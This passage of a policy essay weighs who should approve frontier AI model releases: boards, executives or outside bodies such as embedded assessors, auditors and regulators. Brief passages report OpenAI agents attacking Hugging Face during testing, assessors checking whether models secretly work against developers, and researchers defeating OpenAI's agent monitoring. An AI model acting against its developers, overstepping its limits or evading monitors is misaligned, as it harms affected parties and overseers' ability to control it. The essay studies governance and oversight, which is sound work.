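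Supporters can reply that a veto also gives leadership a reason to prepare better. A refusal delays the launch, and the chief executive then has to explain the delay to staff and investors. A chief executive who expects hard questions from the board will want the answers beforehand. At OpenAI, leadership still makes the release decision, so it cannot easily claim that the board was responsible. This reply is strongest when the board refuses often enough for leadership to worry about it. If directors approve everything, leadership can share the blame with them and has little reason to take more care.

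### What experts wanted in 2023

Before OpenAI had a safety committee, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts about board oversight in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half worked at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each respondent rated up to 50 proposed practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

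One of the practices was a board risk committee, which the survey defined as a permanent committee of directors that "oversees the lab's risk management practices". Of the 37 people who answered this optional question, 30 (81.1 per cent) agreed. Two strongly disagreed and four did not know. The mean score was 1.4, almost exactly the average for all 50 practices. Support was stronger for testing models for dangerous abilities and for outside audits of models, at 98 per cent each.

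The question was about oversight and did not mention a power to refuse a release. Another statement, which 32 of 38 respondents agreed with, comes closer to the case for a veto. It said that at least two people should make critical decisions about developing and deploying models, but the second person could be another executive. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing from the list, one suggestion was a control that would prevent any single person or group from deploying a system that the company's own governance process had found potentially harmful. Another was an independent board, with technical expertise in AI safety, that would put benefits to society above profit. Only one respondent made each suggestion.

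The high agreement is also less informative than it seems, because respondents agreed on average with every practice on the list. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording helped. They did not ask respondents for their reasons, and they acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. The survey is useful mainly as a historical record that, by early 2023, a board risk committee was an ordinary, fairly popular proposal among people in the field, though none of the leading companies seemed to have one. It gives no evidence that such a committee makes releases safer.

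### Evidence from banks

Banks have had risk committees for much longer than AI companies have, and bank losses are easier to measure. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, start from a problem much like the one at an AI company. Bank executives and traders can raise short-term profits by taking risks that rarely go wrong but cause enormous damage when they do. Regulators and investors can't fully restrain them, so a bank may need a strong internal check.

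Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six measures into an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk management was. Four cover the chief risk officer, the person in charge of risk across the whole bank: whether the bank had one, whether they were an executive officer, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two cover the board's risk committee: whether at least one of its independent directors had worked in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

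They then compared the index with tail risk in the following year, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical distance from the average, had tail risk between 5.4 and 13.2 per cent lower, depending on the statistical method. That would reduce the sample's average fall on those days from 4.7 per cent to between 4.4 and 4.1 per cent. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in culture between banks. Banks that had scored well before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

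Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint stronger risk officers, in which case their caution, rather than the controls, would explain the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards, as if each kept to its preferred way of doing business. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but the economists say the explanations are very hard to separate.

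After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test of cause and effect, because it required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024) compares banks on either side of these thresholds, and before and after they complied. It reports no evidence that either requirement changed a bank's risk. The researchers suggested to Case Western Reserve University that some banks might have treated the rules as a nuisance, or appointed people not qualified to catch serious problems. At least one other analysis of the same law found that it reduced risk.

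Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found no fall in risk at banks that the Act forced to adopt a committee. Banks that had voluntarily set one up before the Act had lower risk, especially if the members knew more about risk. They found in interviews that committees actively monitored management rather than just approving its proposals, although tasks required by regulators left them less room to do so. According to Snyder, Stulz has also argued that a separate committee makes sense only where a bank's risks are complex enough to need specialists. Frontier AI probably meets that condition, since few directors could interpret a test of a model's hacking ability without help.

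The bank studies give only modest support to a veto over model releases. Ellul and Yerramilli's index is mostly about an executive, and neither of its board measures covers a power to refuse anything. A bank's share price also reflects its losses every day, whereas a dangerous AI model might do its damage once, years later and mostly to people outside the company. The studies are more useful for thinking about who sits on a committee and why the company has one. OpenAI created its committee voluntarily, but two states have since made it a condition of the company's structure, so it does not fit neatly into either of Stulz's groups. Kolter's expertise is a point in its favour. It would be a bad sign if the committee came to spend its time satisfying the states.

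### Why a board also needs auditors

Schuett argues that directors should not rely on executives for their view of the risks. Directors work part-time, and most of what they know about a model comes from the people whose decision they are meant to check. Executives may tell directors what they want to hear. In the invented model, this dependence raises *b*. If better information lowered *b* from 0.90 to 0.40, the share of dangerous models released would fall from 9 to 4 per cent without any change in the board's formal powers.

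The internal audit team that he recommends would therefore check the company's risk management on the board's behalf. The head of audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks. Suppose Calder's risk officer reports that Heron's filters blocked 98 per cent of attacks. The auditors might add that the attackers were the engineers who had built the filters, and that they had tried for only two days. The directors would then have a specific reason, rather than just a suspicion, to ask for another month.

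Schuett proposes several ways for auditors to find such problems. They could ask how the company chose its tests and which dangers it left out. They could try to predict later test results from earlier ones, to see how well the tests indicate a model's behaviour elsewhere. They could also sit in on meetings and interview staff to learn whether people follow the purpose of the safety framework or only its formal requirements. An engineer whose manager threatens to fire them for raising a concern could take it to the auditors, who could bring it to the board without making sensitive details public.

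Audits would slow some releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be worth it, sometimes even for the company. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

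It is also hard to keep auditors independent of management. Schuett notes that senior executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who report to the board, so he wants outside auditors and testers as well. Staffing may be just as hard, since few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

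## The case for leaving the decision with company leadership

The case for leadership starts from the fact that executives have knowledge that directors lack, though auditors would give directors some of it. The people who build, test and protect a model all work for the chief executive, so on this view the chief executive should decide when to release it and answer to the board for the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed rules of this kind.

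### Why executives might decide better

The evidence about a model changes quickly, and most boards meet only a few times a year. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had fixed in advance, because its best tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand was impractical, according to the change log in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

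Test results also need interpretation. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Someone who has worked with a model for weeks can probably make that judgment better than a director who has read a summary. But subjective judgments leave more room for wishful thinking, and people who have spent weeks on a model usually want to release it. Expertise is therefore a good reason to trust leaders only if their mistakes come mostly from difficult evidence rather than from wanting to launch.

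Executives can also act within hours. Under Anthropic's 2024 plans for its safeguards, staff would respond rapidly whenever someone found a way round the filters, by patching the weakness or, if no patch was ready, adjusting the model's instructions. A board can't meet for every such decision. Leadership can also hold back a whole model, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. But a board veto leaves these powers in place, because it only lets directors stop a release. The need for speed is a reason to let executives withdraw a model without asking anyone, but a much weaker reason to let them launch one alone, since they usually know the launch date well in advance.

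A better argument is that leaving the decision with executives makes it clear who is accountable. If one or two executives approve a release that goes wrong, the board knows whom to question and whom to dismiss. The chief executive can shift blame to a committee that also approved the release, and each committee member can say the decision was collective. Anthropic describes a board's ordinary task as selecting and overseeing the leadership team, especially the chief executive. Directors who voted for a release are less able to do this, because criticising the chief executive's decision means criticising their own. The weakness of this argument is that the board would dismiss executives only after the release had caused harm.

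Part-time directors may also make poor decisions. If they don't understand a test result, they may refuse a useful model to be safe, or approve whatever leadership brings them because the last ten releases went well. In the previous section's invented example, 50 of 1,000 models were dangerous, and leadership released 5 of those 50. If directors decided instead and missed 40 per cent of the dangerous models, they would release 20. At $20 billion of damage each, the total would rise from $100 billion to $400 billion.

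With a veto, directors would review only the models that leadership has already cleared, so with the same error rate they would cut the 5 dangerous releases to 2. Their lack of expertise is therefore a strong objection to putting them in charge of releases, but a much weaker one to letting them refuse. The remaining objections are that they would wrongly hold back some safe models, or that they might never refuse anything.

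### Leadership as judge in its own case

The main objection to letting executives decide whether a model is safe enough is that they are judging their own work and their own launch plan. For example, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's share prospectus. But the strictest rules in Anthropic's safety framework apply to models that can automate AI research. Its executives must therefore judge whether a model has crossed a threshold that the business is trying to reach, knowing that the answer could oblige them to delay the model.

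Taking the decision away from executives can make them less candid. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's view that its old policy had this effect. Crossing a threshold triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A board veto could create a similar incentive. A chief executive who expects directors to block a release after a worrying report may order a narrower test or soften the summary. If the decision stays with leadership, the chief executive can give directors bad news without risking the launch.

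A board veto may plausibly give executives a reason to soften bad news, but so does the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, so this argument against a veto is limited. If directors had no power, the chief executive could be candid at little risk, but that candour would protect nobody. The problem would also shrink if directors got their information from auditors instead of from the executives they might overrule.

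Another reply is that publicity can restrain executives without a veto. Anthropic publishes reports explaining why it thinks the risks of its models are justified, and shares the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call "grading its own homework". Publicity may make executives more careful, but it cannot stop a release they are willing to defend in public.

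### Who approves a release at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, their safeguards and the remaining danger, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release plans that depend on it can go ahead.

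Anthropic does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the scaling officer disagree. The officer's duties include approving relevant release decisions, which suggests he or she could refuse approval. But the officer works for a company that the chief executive runs, and so is less independent than an outside director.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, have different roles depending on the matter.

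| Matter | Who decides | Board's role | Trust's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report and the releases that depend on it | Chief executive and scaling officer | Receives the report and decision afterwards | Receives the same |
| A Risk Report where comparison with other developers' models plays a major role | Chief executive, scaling officer, board and trust | Must approve the report | Must approve the report |
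| Changes to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and scaling officer | Approves them | Gives advice |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Anthropic, with the trust's agreement | Gives advice | Must approve the choice |

Anthropic's board has policy approval, one of the weaker forms of veto. It gets something close to an approval right only when executives rely on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose.

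Suppose three rivals of Calder, the invented company, already sell models about as dangerous as Heron. The chance of a biological attack using one of the four models is 2 per cent a year with Heron on the market and 1.9 per cent without it. Calder's chief executive can argue that Heron adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Each rival can make the same argument about its own model, so all four stay on sale and the risk stays at 2 per cent. Executives can use this reasoning to justify almost any release as long as a competitor is equally careless, so it is sensible to require a second opinion when they rely on it.

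The rule depends on a judgment about whether the comparison with rivals played a "major role", and the policy has the scaling officer interpret its terms. This may weaken the rule, because the executives who want to go ahead may also decide whether they need the board's permission.

The other weakness is that the board's approval may come after a model's release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, which the policy does not expressly require the board to approve. If Calder followed these rules and had published a Risk Report in February, it could release Heron on 5 March and not publish the next full report until August. A board that then refused its approval would be asking Calder to withdraw a model that customers had used for five months.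 Anthropic may ask its board earlier, since the rule refers to a decision "to move forward", but the text can be read as not requiring this.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its best-known promise. The company had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time.

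The old promise already had exceptions. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. Later versions let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, also covered cases where a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could immediately provide. The company would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime, a weaker commitment than keeping the model off the market.

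Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Several stronger measures, including security good enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

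Anthropic still promises to delay a release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, which is when executives would find it hardest to stop. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, but this leaves the choice with the company.

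The rewrite made it harder for a director to challenge a release. Under the old policy, a director could ask whether the required safeguards were in place. Now the director must dispute leadership's judgment that the benefits justify the risk, much as an OpenAI director must dispute whether safeguards are sufficient.

Directors may also learn of decisions later than they used to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the trust received deployment decisions and the evidence behind them before Anthropic went ahead. The current policy promises only that executives will share their decision "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, which may be too late to stop a release.

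Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. As a compromise, they suggested requiring board approval to release any model above a certain capability level. They expected the drawbacks to be relatively small. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without adopting the idea, although the April revision let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

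Under a compromise, directors would vote only on the few models that could do the most damage, and executives would keep the routine decisions, where speed and detailed knowledge matter most. This would address much of the case for leaving the decision with leadership, but it would not settle who declares that a model has reached the level that requires a board vote.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

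Anthropic addresses the worry about self-interested executives by changing who elects the board. In 2023 it created a class of stock, Class T, that gives its holder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they must use their powers to make sure it balances its shareholders' interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

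Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company has some influence over who oversees it but no formal vote.

The trust's power over the board grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority.

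Electing a majority of directors does not give the trustees a veto over a model. Suppose that Calder had the same kind of trust, and its trustees learned on 3 March that Heron would go to customers two days later. They could not order Calder to stop. They could ask the directors they had elected to call a meeting, but those directors might disagree. The trustees could then replace them, but the new directors would still have to meet, overrule the chief executive and ensure that staff complied. OpenAI's committee needs only one vote to halt a release. The trust's power is better suited to changing a company's direction over months than to stopping a launch within days.

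Anthropic has never presented the trust as approving models. In 2023 it expected the board to make the important decisions and the trust to stay out of day-to-day matters and ordinary commercial strategy. The trust's only direct say over releases is its approval of Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic must also notify the trust of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but an ordinary model release probably does not qualify.

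Shareholders can also limit the trust's influence. Most changes to the trust need the trustees to agree, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this "failsafe" because the structure was an experiment, and set the required majority to rise as the trust gained power.

After Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, its seven founders will together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board. The trust will keep its right to elect and remove a majority of directors, so on paper it could still elect a board majority willing to dismiss the chief executive.

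But thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees will hold separate shares that vote only on special matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, the trust can check the chief executive only while either the other founders or the employees are unwilling to override it. That would still be a real check, since employees might object to removing a safeguard they believed in when they joined, but a weaker one than the trust's majority on the board suggests.

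### How twelve safety frameworks treat the board

Most developers leave release decisions to leadership, judging by what they publish. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent, if it did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if it met the highest standard. Overall scores were low, from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

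One criterion was whether a board committee oversees risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean technology company, each scored 90 per cent. Anthropic scored 25 per cent because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no dedicated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10 per cent or less. Stelling and colleagues concluded that in most cases chief executives keep substantial discretion over whether a release goes ahead, without enough challenge from the board.

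The frameworks were much clearer about how leadership decides. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for describing how the company makes a go/no-go decision. Seven scored 10 per cent or less for having anyone whose role is to challenge management's decisions, and seven, including OpenAI's, scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI had the joint-highest score for board oversight, but it had published no commitment to the internal auditors Schuett thinks a board needs.

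The board score also omits differences that matter for a veto. Naver and OpenAI both earned 90 per cent, although Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee, while OpenAI's only lets the board reverse a decision. Anthropic's 25 per cent excludes its trust, which Stelling and colleagues scored separately, at 75 per cent, as an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic came first on governance overall, with 49 per cent to OpenAI's 35, so a company can evidently write detailed governance rules and still leave release decisions to its executives.

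A framework's text is also poor evidence of what a company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have strong internal practices but publish little about them, or may publish promises it does not keep. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. They also scored only whether a process existed, so a board committee that met once a year and approved everything could still score well.

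A Delaware board keeps its legal authority over releases even when the company's score is low. A low score mostly means that the company has not promised to involve its directors. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it is based on version 2.2 of the policy. Anthropic has since given its board and trust a vote on Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

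All four of these developers were among the nine that scored 10 per cent or less for board oversight. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, so an outsider could not tell whether the final decision belonged to a DeepMind executive, a Google committee or someone else. Meta's framework described a decision process in some detail and mentioned a particular leadership team. Meta also committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it had listed. As with marginal risk, the commitment might no longer apply if a competitor had an equally dangerous model.

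Microsoft was the clearest of the four about who is responsible. It gave designated senior executives authority over risk, and its framework falls under the company's normal governance, including independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

xAI left the most to discretion. Its framework scored 10 per cent for explaining how it makes release decisions and zero for formal risk reports to senior management or the board. It said that xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable", without making clear who would decide. Google, Meta and xAI have since signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers a board committee, so their directors may gain a more formal role than these frameworks gave them.

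## The case for placing the power outside the company

A chief executive and a board can disagree about a release, but both depend on the company that wants it. Supporters of outside control would therefore give the final say to someone the company can't appoint, pay or dismiss. Most existing outside checks in the United States let people examine a model, publish criticism or penalise a developer afterwards. The European Commission can go further and have a model taken off the EU market.

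### Why an insider makes a poor final judge

In May 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* pointed out that Anthropic alone judged whether it was following its safety policy, and that a breach carried no outside penalty except perhaps a damaged reputation. Anthropic was cautious in this case, releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. But nobody outside the company could have overruled Anthropic if it had made the opposite judgment.

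Directors are further from a launch than executives, but they still have ties to the company. After the 2025 reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI Group, so its directors oversee a charity whose wealth depends on the company's success. Even if they put the mission first, they may find it hard to halt a release that would fund the charity's work. A business partner can also review models, as Microsoft has done through a safety board it shares with OpenAI, but a partner that sells the models has much the same interest in releasing them.

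A board also governs only one company. In the earlier example of four rivals with similar models, Calder's directors would give up $400 million by holding Heron back and would barely reduce the risk of an attack. A regulator with authority over all four could remove most of the risk, and no company would lose customers to the other three. This argument is weaker if a fifth developer operates outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

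A power to block releases may also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in their attack on Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI's employees had made many decisions along the way, including whether to supervise an unreleased model of unknown ability and how soon to resume testing after a partial fix. The group wants OpenAI's nonprofit to answer for those decisions. Outsiders who tested only finished models would have missed the danger too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk (listed in its *Updates*). An outside check on the period before release needs people inside the company while it trains and uses its models.

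### Assessors who work inside the developer

Outside testers used to have little influence. METR tried out GPT-4 and an early Claude model under confidentiality agreements. It lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform a release. OpenAI later brought in more outside testers. For GPT-5, they examined subjects including hacking, deception and help with laboratory work, and OpenAI used the results to supplement its own tests.

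An embedded assessor gets a desk and access to internal systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

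Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, at which evaluators would get more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge. It expects evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators.

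UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank inspector works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only report. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs would rather have the six researchers there than not, but he thinks they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will miss things as a result.

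OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. Most of their work concerns alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees it can interview |
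| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

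The work is short. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results inform release decisions. METR has a preliminary agreement for a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but the scope is not settled.

Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds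 no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The public would become somewhat more suspicious of OpenAI, but readers would not learn that the system was off.

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, which will probably make worried engineers hesitate to get in touch. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing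 information improperly during outside safety work. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly.

*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and sets different terms for each group. thezvi thinks the assessors are well chosen and the investigations valuable, but notes that none of the investigations checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That omission matters most for a board veto, because directors need to know whether leadership has followed the rules it claims to have applied.

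OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but the critics are right about the promise, because an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary access. Narrow assessments can still be useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

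None of this lets an assessor stop a release. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the report's use of a staff survey because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. It also thought the argument missed a way AI could substantially accelerate research. This was a serious public criticism of the kind of judgment on which releases depend, but it did not oblige Anthropic to withhold or withdraw anything unless someone with authority over releases acted on it.

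### The White House accord

Under the accord of 29 September 2026, outside findings would go to people who have that authority. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee must "receive reports from" both the internal and external checkers and make sure the company fixes any problems they find, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

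A company that followed this closely would make its directors less dependent on leadership. If Calder's evaluator broke Heron's filters in an afternoon, the committee would hear about it from the evaluator, not only from the chief executive's summary. But the accord does not expressly let the committee halt a release, a power OpenAI's committee already has. Directors could argue that they can't ensure a fix without holding the model back, and leadership could answer that it will fix the problem after launch.

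The accord is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord fits on one page and that President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". It provides for no government-appointed auditor or common way of testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an evaluator and agree on how much the evaluator sees. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

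OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, since it asks only for independent assessments of a company's controls. That standard is much easier to meet than employee-like access.

### What the states require

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 makes audits mandatory for frontier developers, so a company can't avoid them by declining to sign an agreement. An auditor compares what a company did with a standard, while an assessor such as METR can also search for dangers that no standard covers.

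An audit, like a board's approval of a release policy, is only as useful as the standard is precise. If Calder had promised thirty days of outside attacks on Heron's filters and an auditor found records of only twelve, directors could act on the breach without understanding how the filters work. A promise of "sufficient" safeguards would give the auditor very little to check.

A company may be required to undergo an audit without having to wait for the result before releasing a model. An auditor who visits once a year will mostly examine models that are already on sale. To give auditors a veto, a legislature would have to forbid each release until they approved it. Developers would then have a strong reason to look for lenient auditors, so the law would also need to control who chooses and pays them.

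California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law covers some of what happens before a release.

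A California developer can publish its report and release the model on the same day. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which would hardly deter Calder from a release worth $400 million. Directors can still compare the disclosures with what leadership has told them.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature and the governor later agreed on amendments that removed this prohibition and made the law more like California's. The final version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

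### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. Where necessary, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that ignores these requests up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

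The European Commission has a reversal right, meaning it can have a model withdrawn after release, but developers don't need its approval to launch. Officials must therefore notice a danger, gather evidence and act, and by then customers will often have the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert them to a risk. The Commission can also discuss the problem with the developer first and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. This may produce a safer model without a withdrawal, but it takes time.

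If Calder launched Heron in Europe on the dates given earlier, the Commission would have 32 days to act between the first customers' access and the publication of the weights. If its investigation took two months, the Commission could still make Calder shut down its own European service, but it could not retrieve copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

The EU also tries to improve how companies make the decision, through a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, and Meta declined. Under the code, a company should assign clear responsibility for severe risks at several levels. The management body in its supervisory role (roughly the board, in an American company) oversees the process, for example through a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent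 body does so. Named executives manage the risks from the models they are responsible for, and a senior executive who doesn't run the core business supports and monitors that work. Internal auditors, or others in a similar position, tell the overseeing body whether the process is adequate.

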